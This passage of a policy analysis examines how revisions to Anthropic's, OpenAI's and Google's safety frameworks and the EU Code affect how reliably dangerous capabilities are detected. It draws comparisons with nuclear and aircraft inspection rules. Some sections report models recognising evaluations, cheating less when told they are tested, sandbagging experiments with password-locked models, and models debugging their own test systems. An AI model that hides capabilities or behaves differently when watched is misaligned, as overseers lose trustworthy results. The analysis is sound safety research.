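Without a gap, the alert always comes before the threshold. A 2× gap breaks that guarantee, because growth between assessments already uses up all but a factor of 1.5 of the buffer. With a 5× gap, the model must reach five times the alert level before it can set off the alert, which takes an extra 8.8 months at ninefold annual growth.

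These figures assume that the evaluators set the alert for a fully elicited model. If they set it using the same weak elicitation as the tests, a constant gap does no harm, because it lowers the alert and the scores equally. A revision makes a dangerous capability easier to miss when it cuts elicitation but leaves the alert unchanged. In the earlier virology example, the alert was at 60%. If a company stops using expert prompts and scores fall by ten points, it should lower the alert to 50%. This adjustment works only if every model's score falls by about the same amount. A newer model's score may fall further, for instance because the model is better at using tools that the weaker test leaves out.

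The gap also grows after the test. Anthropic informally estimates that improvements made after training amount to 3× a year. At that rate, a model that evaluators had elicited perfectly at release would have a gap of 1.7× after six months and 3× after a year, with no change to its weights. If it was 2.5× below a threshold at release, it would reach the threshold in ten months through better tools and prompts. Outsiders can't apply all of these improvements to a model they can reach only through the company's servers, so the gap for such a model probably grows more slowly.

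### Anthropic's figure of 1%

Under its first policy, Anthropic counted a model as dangerous if it had certain capabilities either immediately or after further work costing less than 1% of its total training cost. The company removed the 1% figure in October 2024. Its change log describes the old method as "using 1% of compute for elicitation," but the original policy did not require evaluators to use that much compute. Anthropic promised only that they would use something close to its best elicitation techniques.

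The old figure guaranteed less than it seemed to. A team could spend 0.01% of the training cost, find nothing, and conclude that nobody spending 1% would find anything either. The figure also covered only cost, though a good scaffold may need little computation but take a specialist months to write. And it rose with the cost of training, from $1 million for a $100 million model to $10 million for a $1 billion model, though the attackers might be no richer.

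It did give outsiders something to check. If someone brought out a dangerous capability in the $100 million model with $200,000 of fine-tuning, the model had exceeded the threshold from the start. Anthropic had also committed that if a released model turned out to be able to pass the danger tests, it would stop deploying the model to new customers and examine existing uses for serious risks.

Under the replacement, Anthropic's researchers had to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results from the model, even with enough resources to indicate what realistic attackers could do. They had to allow for jailbreaks and stolen weights, and test models without safety training. At a minimum, they would do basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often.

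In some ways this was a better standard. The danger depends on what an attacker can do, and a wealthy group that stole a cheap model could spend far more than 1% of what the model cost to train. The minimum was also useful, because the first policy had been that specific only about autonomy tests.

But under the new wording, Anthropic could reduce its elicitation effort by assuming weaker attackers. The assessment allowed for techniques available to a "moderately resourced group" without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. Under the 1% definition, a dangerous capability that only Anthropic's own best methods could elicit still counted if eliciting it was cheap enough. Under the new definition, it might not count, even though a state with a skilled AI laboratory could use similar methods on stolen weights.

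The policy also let researchers extrapolate instead of doing as much work as an attacker might. For its lower weapons threshold, Anthropic assumed attackers would have funding and up to a year, but it hoped to finish testing and decide in about a month. Some extrapolation was therefore unavoidable, but the policy did not limit how much. It also did not require experiments on every gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting, since researchers only had to "consider" these gains.

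Anthropic again reasoned, as it had when dropping the buffer, that specific methods can go out of date. That is plausible, especially now that reinforcement learning contributes so much to new models and a thief might gain a lot by spending more than 1%. But it is a better reason to update the figure than to remove it. The company could have kept a minimum budget and added the comparison with attackers.

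Anthropic has since dropped the comparison with attackers too. The main text of version 3.4 has no elicitation clause. Anthropic instead promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and sharing what it finds. No change-log entry after February 2026 mentions the removal, so it almost certainly happened in that month's rewrite. The change log still contains the 2024 entry about matching attackers' efforts, so a reader in a hurry could easily assume the requirement is still in force.

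### The missing techniques in 2024

Some of Anthropic's tests in 2024 lacked step-by-step reasoning and repeated attempts, which are among the least resource-intensive forms of elicitation. The company said its internal report had disclosed the omissions and that it was now tracking such gaps systematically. It believed that "the risk of substantial under-elicitation is low."

The staff member who answered critics of the update conceded the shortfall and relied instead on the models' distance from the thresholds. The results were roughly right if the elicitation gap was small, and even if a large gap made them wrong, they might still have led to the right decision. A 5× gap doesn't affect the decision when a model is 20× below the alert threshold, but it can make a model that is 3× past the threshold appear to be below it.

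The staff member's defence is the more convincing of the two, and it was probably right about the models of 2024, but it depends on an estimate of how far the models were from the thresholds. In the same review, Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not give confident predictions about the safety buffer and that it had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions. Although the company could reasonably believe that its models were far from the thresholds, it could not say with much confidence how large an elicitation gap would be safe.

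Anthropic could identify the omissions as a shortfall because its policy at the time included a standard for elicitation. If evaluators left out the same techniques today, an outside reviewer checking compliance with version 3.4 would have to decide whether the evaluators had made a "significant effort". So the company's internal record of elicitation gaps, if it still keeps one, would be more useful to a screener than the policy text.

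### OpenAI's promise to test fine-tuned models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to testing versions of its models fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, with no safeguards in place, to measure the "worst known case" in each area. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, an analysis of the beta version, summarised the first step as fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities and then testing the result with and without safeguards.

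OpenAI also planned for improvements in elicitation. In one of its example scenarios, staff discover a much more effective prompting technique and now estimate that a model in training is on course to reach Critical cyber capability within six months. They ask for an urgent review, and the company stops developing the model until it has adequate protections.

Version 2, from April 2025, makes fine-tuning depend on the access users will have. OpenAI tests with its most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses on safety grounds. It says evaluators should tailor these measures to the expected access, for example by fine-tuning a model "if the weights will be released."

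A good argument for this is that people who can use a model only through a chat window can't fine-tune it, so testing a version trained for misuse would overstate what they could do. If OpenAI later widens that access, it may have to assess the model again.

The new wording nevertheless lets OpenAI release a closed model without testing a version trained for misuse, which is a problem if someone steals the weights. Suppose a model would reach High only after fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning it tests below High, so the framework doesn't require the security controls for High. A thief could then steal the weights more easily and do the fine-tuning that the evaluators skipped. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI avoided this by basing a model's security requirements on test results for versions without safeguards, including fine-tuned ones.

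The old promise had gaps too. It did not specify how much training to do or what standard the training data had to meet, so a few hours of fine-tuning on a small set of examples might have satisfied it. Its value also depended on OpenAI keeping it.

### Shorter testing at OpenAI

On April 11, 2025, the *Financial Times* reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

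The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had only partly kept its fine-tuning promise. It had fine-tuned an older, less capable model, but had not published fine-tuning results for newer ones such as o1 and o3-mini. OpenAI responded that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and was confident in its methods.

Automation can run a fixed set of tests faster, but it is less clear how far it can replace a search for capabilities that nobody has thought to test. Suppose testers take two months on average to find an elusive capability, with the same chance of success each day. They would find it within six months 95% of the time, within one month 39% of the time, and within a week 11% of the time. If automation made the search three times as fast, they would still find it within a week only about 29% of the time.

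OpenAI published version 2 of its framework four days after the article. Version 2 sets no minimum testing time. If no automated score reaches the level OpenAI chose in advance, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude the model is below the threshold and recommend nothing further. The new fine-tuning clause also brought the text closer to the practice the *Financial Times* had described, so here too OpenAI had loosened its practice before revising the text.

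The evidence since then is mixed. The gpt-oss experiment in August 2025 was the kind of misuse training OpenAI had promised in 2023, but gpt-oss has open weights, and version 2 also calls for fine-tuning open-weight models. A year later, the first round of testing on Astra took only several days, but its unclear result led to more than three weeks of further testing.

A short first round of testing does little harm when an unclear result leads to a longer one. It is most dangerous when evaluators find nothing, because they then have no obvious reason to continue. A screener who learns that a company has shortened its testing should therefore ask what the company does when evaluators find nothing. As a safeguard, evaluators could spend several months studying some of the models that pass the quick tests.

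### Google's wording and the European standard

Google promises to test its models with "appropriate" scaffolding and other augmentations, so that it also assesses the systems people are likely to build with them. The aim is sensible, but "appropriate" sets no minimum, and Google never had a figure like Anthropic's 1% to remove. Evaluators could cut the attempts at each task from 50 to five without clearly breaking the promise, and Google would not have to revise its framework.

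The EU's Code of Practice is more demanding. A developer that signs it must use state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimise the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities, even if the model deliberately underperforms. Examples include changing how much computation the model can use to answer, adding scaffolding and tools, fine-tuning it and writing better prompts. The developer's elicitation must at least match what the relevant misuse actors could manage, and it must match the context in which people are expected to use the model, for instance by providing equivalent tools.

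The Code therefore combines the ideas behind Anthropic's 2024 clause and Google's. Evaluators can't leave out powerful tools that a model's users will have just because a typical attacker is unskilled. They also can't skip fine-tuning just because ordinary users won't have the weights, if the likely attackers could fine-tune a stolen model. This second requirement could close the gap in OpenAI's version 2 if OpenAI treats theft as a realistic route to misuse.

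All three companies have signed the Code, so a clause missing from a voluntary framework may still appear in another document. Anthropic says it uses separate documents to address regulatory requirements that go beyond its policy. A screener should read those before concluding that version 3.4 leaves elicitation entirely to the company's discretion. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept a risk, but doesn't give their size, and a 2× margin in effective compute would not make up for a 5× elicitation gap.

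The Code also leaves a lot to judgement. Its "state of the art" standard has the advantage of rising as methods improve, but the people who know the best methods mostly work for the developers. The developer also decides which attackers are relevant. The lighter tests at trigger points are exempt from the full standard, so poor elicitation there may lead evaluators to wrongly conclude that a model in development doesn't need a deeper assessment yet.

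The numbers that would most help a screener judge words such as "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art" are one model's scores at several levels of effort. If a model solves 30% of tasks with a budget of $100 each and 45% with $1,000, the evaluators have probably not found its limit, and testing with a lower budget would miss some of what it can do. If the score stays at 30% however many attempts, tools and dollars they add, the company can probably spend less on that test without missing much, at least until someone finds a better technique.

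## Weak tests and models that recognise them

A test can miss a capability even when evaluators have elicited the model well. They may have tried too few times, or the test may measure the wrong thing or be so easy that strong models all score about the same. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. These failures all lower step (c), and a revision can cause any of them without changing the rules on elicitation.

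### Too few attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task one time in ten. If evaluators let it try 30 times, they will see no success about 4% of the time. With ten attempts they will see none 35% of the time, and with five, 59%. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Success rate per attempt | No success in 30 attempts | In 10 attempts | In 5 attempts |
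|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 11% | 33% |
| 10% | 4% | 35% | 59% |
| 5% | 21% | 60% | 77% |
| 2% | 55% | 82% | 90% |

A company that cuts a test from 30 attempts to ten saves two thirds of the work but becomes eight times as likely to miss a model with a 10% success rate. If this were its only test, and the other steps worked as in the earlier baseline, the detection probability would fall from 78% to 53%. The published result, "no successes in ten attempts", would sound almost as reassuring as "no successes in 30". But after 30 failures, evaluators can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 10%. After ten failures, they can be equally confident only that it is below 26%, and after five, below 45%.

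Evaluators can sometimes run fewer attempts without making a test less likely to detect a capability. If one success is enough to show that a model has the capability, they can stop at the first. With a limit of 30 attempts, they would need fewer than ten on average for a model with a 10% success rate, and the test would detect exactly as much as one that always ran all 30. A screener should object to this kind of change only if it lowers the maximum number of attempts.

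Many tests produce a score instead, and shortening these tests makes both missed alerts and false alarms more likely. In the earlier virology example, a score of 60% set off the alert. A model that would get 70% right on an unlimited supply of questions falls short of the alert about 1% of the time on a 100-question test and 11% of the time on a 20-question test. A weaker model that would get 50% right sets off a false alarm 3% of the time on the long test and 25% on the short one. The company could lower the short test's alert to 50% to catch the stronger model more reliably, but then the weaker one would set it off 59% of the time. Staff who see that many false alarms will probably start to ignore them.

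It also matters which questions the company drops. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages of creating a threat, from the idea to the release. If the company removed every question about one stage, the average score might barely change, but the test could no longer detect progress at that stage. Thirty attempts at one task can't replace 30 different tasks, because they show only how reliably the model does that one task.

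Trials with human experts have the smallest samples because they cost so much. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a trial Anthropic ran for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which experts used the model on two difficult biological and chemical scenarios. In each scenario, most of the 16 participants who answered said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If one participant in ten could have produced a feasible plan, 16 independent participants would still have produced none about 19% of the time. The participants worked in teams, so there were fewer than 16 independent results.

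### Automated tests and occasional deep dives

OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance for each of its automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations. This threshold is a score suggesting that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The slower deep dives are supposed to check the automated results.

There is a good case for this arrangement. OpenAI releases models too often to run a laboratory study on each one. Choosing the score in advance makes it harder for staff to decide afterwards that a worrying result doesn't count. Automation also solves most of the sample-size problem, since a thousand automated attempts may cost less than one expert trial.

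But more attempts don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. OpenAI describes its automated tests as measuring proxies. A thousand written questions about laboratory work will give a precise estimate of how well a model answers such questions, but the model may be much better or worse at guiding a beginner at a bench. Only a deep dive can show whether models that do well on the questions also guide beginners well.

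The framework is vague about when deep dives happen. Its introduction calls for "periodic" ones, but the procedure lets the Safety Advisory Group decide whether to request one for more evidence. Since the group may close the case when the automated scores stay low, deep dives will tend to go to models that already look dangerous. They can correct false alarms, but a dangerous model that the automated tests missed usually won't get one.

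The remedy is to do some deep dives on models with reassuring automated results, though evidence still builds up slowly. Suppose one reassuring result in ten is wrong, and a deep dive always finds the mistake. A developer that does ten such deep dives still has a 35% chance of finding no mistakes. If a developer argues that its deep dives have never contradicted its automated tests, the screener should ask how many it did and how it chose the models.

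A revision that replaces expert trials with automated tests may still be an improvement if the old trials were rare and the new tests run on every model. The screener needs at least one comparison of the two methods on the same models. Without it, the company is asking others to trust the automated tests because they cost less.

### Prespecified tests or an argument

Anthropic went further in October 2024 and stopped treating prespecified test results as decisive. Its first policy had set a result that would count as an alarm, such as a model passing half of a list of autonomy tasks. The new policy required staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

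Anthropic's change log gives three reasons for replacing a fixed list of tests with an affirmative case for safety. Predefined tests may miss emerging risks, they may be too conservative compared with the real threshold, and the most accurate tests change so often that it isn't practical for the board to approve them in advance. The new approach also shifts the burden of proof, because staff have to explain why a model is safe and a gap in the evidence counts against it. With a fixed list, a model that triggers none of the tests passes even if the staff who tested it are uneasy.

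One critic of the update complained at the time that Anthropic had abandoned predefined tests, then withdrew part of the complaint when another reader pointed out that the first policy had never fully specified its tests. The first policy also let Anthropic decide, after an alarm, that the test had been overly conservative. The critic's remaining objection seems right. The old policy at least aimed for a condition that depended on a test result, while the new one made everything depend on an internal judgement that the document hardly described.

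The company's 2026 system cards provide an example of such an argument. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of the company's second biological and chemical threshold, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion, on the grounds that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in the earlier model.

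This argument is better than a bare assertion because evaluators could notice if a later model overcame those weaknesses. It would be stronger if the company stated how much improvement would be enough to change its conclusion. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the second biological threshold, but wanted to know what higher score would have triggered it. He called the company's marginal assessments "a function of vibes", though he thinks they mostly lead to good decisions. He worries that each model will do slightly better than the last until one overcomes the remaining weaknesses, and he isn't convinced that the present method would catch this in advance.

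Outside reviewers can also find an affirmative case inadequate. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reached that conclusion about Anthropic's argument for Claude Opus 4.6. Under the old kind of rule, a reviewer could have checked whether the model passed half the tasks, but METR had to assess the whole argument and used non-public material to do it. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem, which is that developers may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment is.

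In terms of the four steps, the change could raise *c*, because staff can use the best tests available, and lower *d*, because no result forces them to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold. If *c* rises from 0.8 to 0.85 and *d* falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the baseline's detection probability drops from 65% to 62%. If *d* falls by a small enough amount, the detection probability rises instead. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the 2024 change raised or lowered it.

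A developer could keep the freedom to change its tests and still write down, before each round, which results would lead it to conclude that the model had crossed a capability threshold. If staff then replaced a test, they would record which result on the new test would count. The board would not need to approve anything in advance, and a reviewer could later compare the recorded criteria with the decision. If a company does this, a screener should treat the removal of prespecified tests as much less serious, and should ask to see the dated records.

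### When models outgrow a test

A test can rule out a capability only if models without the capability fail it. A saturated test can't do that, because every new model passes. Passing an easy test leaves open whether a model is dangerous, so evaluators need a harder test.

Retiring a saturated test is therefore often harmless. According to *Overview*, a third party's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model solved 100% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but scored 0.83 on CyberGym, another cybersecurity test. A company that dropped Cybench and kept CyberGym would have lost very little information about the model's hacking ability. When models saturate CyberGym too, the company will need a different test.

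The replacement is sometimes unnecessary. Anthropic already treats its strongest models as able to help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, and applies safeguards accordingly. Dropping the tests for that threshold therefore doesn't make a crossing less likely to be detected, although the company may still want them to judge how strong its safeguards must be. A screener should instead protect the tests for the second threshold.

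Automated AI research is the harder case. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its most difficult software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but couldn't establish one. The model solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had previously tested, and METR concluded that it would need to develop more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. It still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread nuanced instructions and made poor choices about what to measure in an open-ended task.

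By September, when METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, it was relying mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. It ran only a few tests itself, over ten business days. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again combined some testing with information from the company, and found a substantial improvement over Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks where success is easy to verify. More information from inside a company can improve an assessment, but an outside evaluator that depends on the developer's own scores will share any mistakes in them, so its assessment is less independent than it appears.

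Anthropic had the same problem with its own tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, noted that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic now relies partly on evidence of whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's research. The card for Opus 5.5 reports no sustained doubling attributable to AI.

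That measure can't saturate in the same way, and it is closer to what people fear than a programming score is. However, it tends to come late, because staff have to use a model for some time before anyone can see the pace change. For this threshold, that use is itself a form of exposure to the risk. In its own threshold for self-improvement, OpenAI labels a superhuman research agent a leading indicator and a measured speed-up a lagging one. Anthropic's threshold also covers an expected doubling, but much of the evidence for expecting one used to come from the tests that are now saturated.

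When a revision drops a saturated test, a screener should find out what replaces it and whether the replacement can establish, before exposure, whether the model has the capability. If no test can, the safest course is to assume that it does, as OpenAI did when it could not rule out that a model had crossed a capability threshold. If a company retires a test because every model passes it and then reports no evidence of a dangerous capability, the report is misleading, because those passes were a warning sign.

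### Models that suspect a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on a test. Evaluation awareness doesn't imply sandbagging, since a model may recognise a test and still do its best.

Evaluation awareness is now very common. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. Anthropic's own figures are lower because, as cheema explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the company inspects a model's internal workings and counts only the transcripts in which awareness appears to shape a real choice. The share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared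 with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

Neither figure shows how much test results would change if the model did not suspect a test. A model that suspects a test 96% of the time might be just as suspicious in ordinary use, and then its behaviour in tests would be a fair guide to its ordinary behaviour. Test results can mislead when its level of suspicion differs between the two settings. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic estimates neither the direction nor the size of suspicion's effect on test results.

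A little evidence suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, in a setting that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line at the start of the instructions saying that the setting was part of a benchmark cut the share of runs in which the model took the forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a couple of days on this work, used a single setting, and calls it very tentative. The hint was also far more obvious than anything in a normal test.

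These results concern how models behave, whereas a capability test measures what they can do. A model that cheats less when watched is not hiding a skill, and there is little public evidence that a frontier model has deliberately failed a test for weapons knowledge or hacking. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a direct check for deliberate failure, in which an AI system reviewed the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote down while working. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR also had OpenAI complete a checklist meant to show that the results weren't misleading.

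That check may not last. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that much of what people know about sandbagging comes from reading models' reasoning, and recommends preserving the ability to do so. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that let overseers catch a model's misbehaviour and found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case partly on the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists among its limitations that those capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than the company believes.

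More realistic tests can help. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. The classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones and correctly identified existing safety tests as tests, so the model can probably detect that those tests are artificial too. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had more success with simulated work inside an AI company. They asked four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to tell transcripts of the simulation from real use, and the models did little better than chance. Those models are now well behind the frontier, and Mythos 5.2 may be able to tell the difference.

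### Recovering a hidden capability

Researchers have studied sandbagging mostly by building models that do it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to show certain skills only when a password appeared and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the skills without the password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality examples of the task often restored full performance and sometimes unlocked other hidden skills. Reinforcement learning often worked when the researchers could score answers but had no examples.

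The method was less reliable without good examples. This is a serious limit for the most dangerous capabilities, because if a model can do something no human expert can, nobody can write the examples.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, describes a test with two opposing teams. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and the other tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Prompting the models in different ways did not consistently bring out the missing ability, but training them did, even with a single correct demonstration of the task. Training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

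That last problem matters less for a capability assessment, because evaluators who want to know whether a model has crossed a threshold can use the higher score, whatever caused the jump. The larger concern is that the researchers trained their models to underperform, and a model that learned to do so by itself might respond differently to further training.

The finding is a second reason to regret OpenAI's decision to tie fine-tuned testing to the access users will have. Even if users can't fine-tune a closed model, OpenAI can, and doing so helps to check whether the model is holding back. Version 2 lists sandbagging as a research category, with a potential response of using elicitation that overcomes the problem or assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's capabilities. Either would be a good safeguard if OpenAI made it a firm rule.

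### Why more rounds don't help

Later rounds can make up for too few attempts in earlier ones. Three rounds of ten attempts find a capability as often as one round of 30, as long as the rounds are independent and exposure hasn't begun by the third. But a model that recognises a test in March and holds back will probably recognise it again in June. The misses then recur in every round, as with any other shared blind spot, and testing twice as often just repeats the wrong result. If successive models also get better at spotting tests, later rounds could miss more.

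More frequent testing therefore doesn't make up for dropping a safeguard against sandbagging. These safeguards include reading the model's reasoning, training the model on a task before concluding that it can't do it, keeping tests realistic, and limiting the model's role in its own assessment. IAPS reports that developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the systems that tested them, which would give a misaligned model a chance to sabotage the test.

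A safeguard missing from a new framework may still appear in the documents a developer writes to comply with the EU's Code of Practice. Besides its rule on elicitation, the Code requires safety margins that allow for uncertainty in the assessment (Apollo Research, 2026).

If the safeguard doesn't survive there, losing it matters even if nobody has yet caught a frontier model hiding a dangerous skill, because these safeguards are how anyone would catch one. A company that stops reading its models' reasoning will save staff time and see no change in its test scores, so its own results won't show that anything has gone wrong.

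## How nuclear plants, aircraft inspection and cancer screening judge a cut in testing

Nuclear plant operators, aircraft engineers and doctors who run cancer screening have all had to decide whether they could test less without missing more faults or cancers. They can't judge this by the number they find, because weaker testing finds fewer and so makes the record look better. Each field has ways to estimate what a cut would hide, and parts of those methods suit AI capability assessments.

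### Faults in idle equipment

Nuclear plants have pumps, valves and generators that stand idle until an emergency. If a backup pump breaks while idle, nobody knows until the next test, or until the plant needs the pump. Suppose pumps of this kind break at a steady rate λ and staff test them at intervals of τ. A pump is equally likely to break at any point between two tests, so on average it stays broken and unnoticed for half an interval. The share of time for which it is unavailable without anyone knowing is about

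λτ/2,

provided that breakdowns are rare, the test always reveals them, and staff repair the pump at once.

A pump that breaks once every 20 years on average has a λ of 0.05 a year. If staff test it every three months, it is unavailable for 0.05 × 0.25 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.6% of the time, or a little over two days a year. Testing it every six months raises this to 1.25%, or about four and a half days. The formula multiplies the rate of breakdowns by τ/2, the mean delay for a perfect AI assessment.

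Many safety systems have two pumps, so that one can break without disaster. If the pumps break independently, doubling the interval between tests quadruples the share of time for which both are broken. That share is also 1.6 times as large when staff always test the pumps together as when they space the tests evenly. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US nuclear industry's trade association, gives formulas for different schedules in *Risk-Informed Technical Specifications Initiative 5b* (2007).

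But shared causes are usually a bigger problem than coincidences. If 5% of breakdowns in the example have a cause that disables both pumps, such as a bad batch of lubricant, the plant loses both pumps to shared causes about eight times as often as to coincidence. Plant analysts therefore have to include shared causes in their calculations, much as a screener has to allow for blind spots that AI tests share.

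### How US plants lengthen an interval

A US nuclear plant's licence traditionally set out how staff test each safety system and how often. Under a *surveillance frequency control programme*, the operator can change the frequency, but the test methods stay in the licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, approved the Nuclear Energy Institute's procedure for making these changes. The NRC also has its own guide to such changes, *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021), known as Regulatory Guide 1.177.

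An operator normally lengthens the interval between tests by one step, for example from monthly to quarterly or from quarterly to six-monthly. Analysts then calculate how much the change adds to the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. A single change must add less than one in a million, and all changes under the programme must together add less than one in 100,000, measured from a fixed starting point. The limits for a large early release of radioactivity are ten times stricter.

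In the pump example, suppose the plant has an accident once in 10,000 years in which only this pump can prevent core damage. Moving from three-monthly to six-monthly tests makes the pump unavailable for an extra 0.625% of the time. That adds 0.0001 × 0.00625, or about 0.6 in a million, to the yearly chance of core damage, which is within the limit. The analysts must then repeat the calculation with a failure rate three times as high, because the true rate may well be higher than their estimate. This gives 1.9 in a million, which is over the limit. The operator can choose a shorter interval or argue to an expert panel that the higher failure rate is unrealistic.

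The panel consists of the plant's own specialists, so this is a form of self-regulation, but they must document their reasons so that the NRC can audit them. They can also introduce a large change in stages. Afterwards staff monitor the equipment, and if the longer interval contributed to failed tests, the panel must restore the old interval. None of the AI frameworks has an equivalent rule for reversing a revision that works badly.

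The procedure has weak points. An operator needs only three satisfactory tests in a row to lengthen a test interval a second time, if the interval is six months or less. A pump that broke ten times as often as the one in the example would still have a 47% chance of passing three six-monthly tests. The running total also leaves out changes that analysts assessed only in words, and it can leave out very small changes after an update to the plant's risk model.

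AI developers could still copy the running total. Three revisions that each cut the detection probability by 10% look minor individually, but together they cut it by 27%. Developers could also copy the rule that keeps test methods fixed while the interval changes. In October 2024, Anthropic doubled its calendar interval, dropped its fixed buffer and removed its 1% elicitation figure in a single revision, so nobody could judge the longer interval on its own. According to an NRC notice, the nuclear programme also excludes tests whose timing depends on an event or on the condition of the equipment. An operator would have to justify relaxing one of those triggers separately.

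The risk limits are much harder to copy because they require a value for λ. Plant analysts can take failure rates from industry data or from their own plant's history. AI developers have seen only a few crossings, and the rate isn't steady, since a model close to a threshold is far more likely to cross it in the next month than one far from it. If a developer doubles its testing interval while faster progress doubles the rate of crossings, λτ/2 becomes four times as large. A screener can work out that ratio without knowing λ, but needs λ to tell whether λτ/2 is below an acceptable limit.

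### When a new method makes a plant look safer

Changing how a danger is analysed is a separate issue from changing how often it is tested for. The US regulation 10 CFR 50.59 sets out which changes a nuclear plant operator can make without first asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). One of its criteria covers the methods used to show that a plant could survive an accident. According to an NRC inspection manual, changing any element of such a method counts as a departure from it "unless the results of the analysis are conservative or essentially the same."

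"Conservative" here means closer to the safety limit. Suppose the old calculation predicts a peak pressure of 45 units in an accident, against a limit of 50. If a new calculation predicts 47, the operator can adopt it without approval. If it predicts 40, the operator needs approval, even if the new method is more accurate, because the plant appears to have a larger safety margin although nothing about it has changed. The NRC's newer rules for reactors, in Part 53, include the same test, with an exception for methods the regulator has already approved.

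People have misread this rule. According to a comment on draft guidance, published by the NRC, "essentially the same" describes the results, not the size of the change in method. A tiny change in a formula can change the result a lot. The NRC later proposed revising its guide because the industry guidance it had endorsed contained "potentially misleading statements" about the definition.

In a safety framework, a new method that makes the same model look further from a capability threshold is like a nuclear method that predicts a lower pressure. A screener can apply the nuclear rule by asking for results from both the old and new methods on the same model. If the new method is at least as cautious, the developer can adopt it. Otherwise, someone independent should approve it first. Developers could then replace outdated tests without waiting for approval, unless the new tests make models look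 safer.

The comparison is harder when the old method has stopped working, as with Anthropic's saturated tests for automated AI research. Anthropic has partly replaced them by measuring the pace of its own research, which tends to give a late warning. The new measure is therefore less cautious and would probably need approval under the nuclear rule, although Anthropic had good reason to look for a replacement.

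### The largest crack an inspection might miss

Aircraft engineers assume that metal parts already contain cracks. They need to know how large a crack each inspection method could miss. A *probability-of-detection curve* plots the chance of finding a crack against its size. It starts near zero for tiny cracks and rises towards 100% for large ones.

The US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009) is the usual guide to producing these curves. Inspectors examine specimens with cracks of known sizes, and statisticians fit a curve to the hits and misses. Engineers read off the crack size that inspectors find 90% of the time. Because the trial is only a sample, they use a somewhat larger size, for which they can be 95% confident that the chance of detection is at least 90%.

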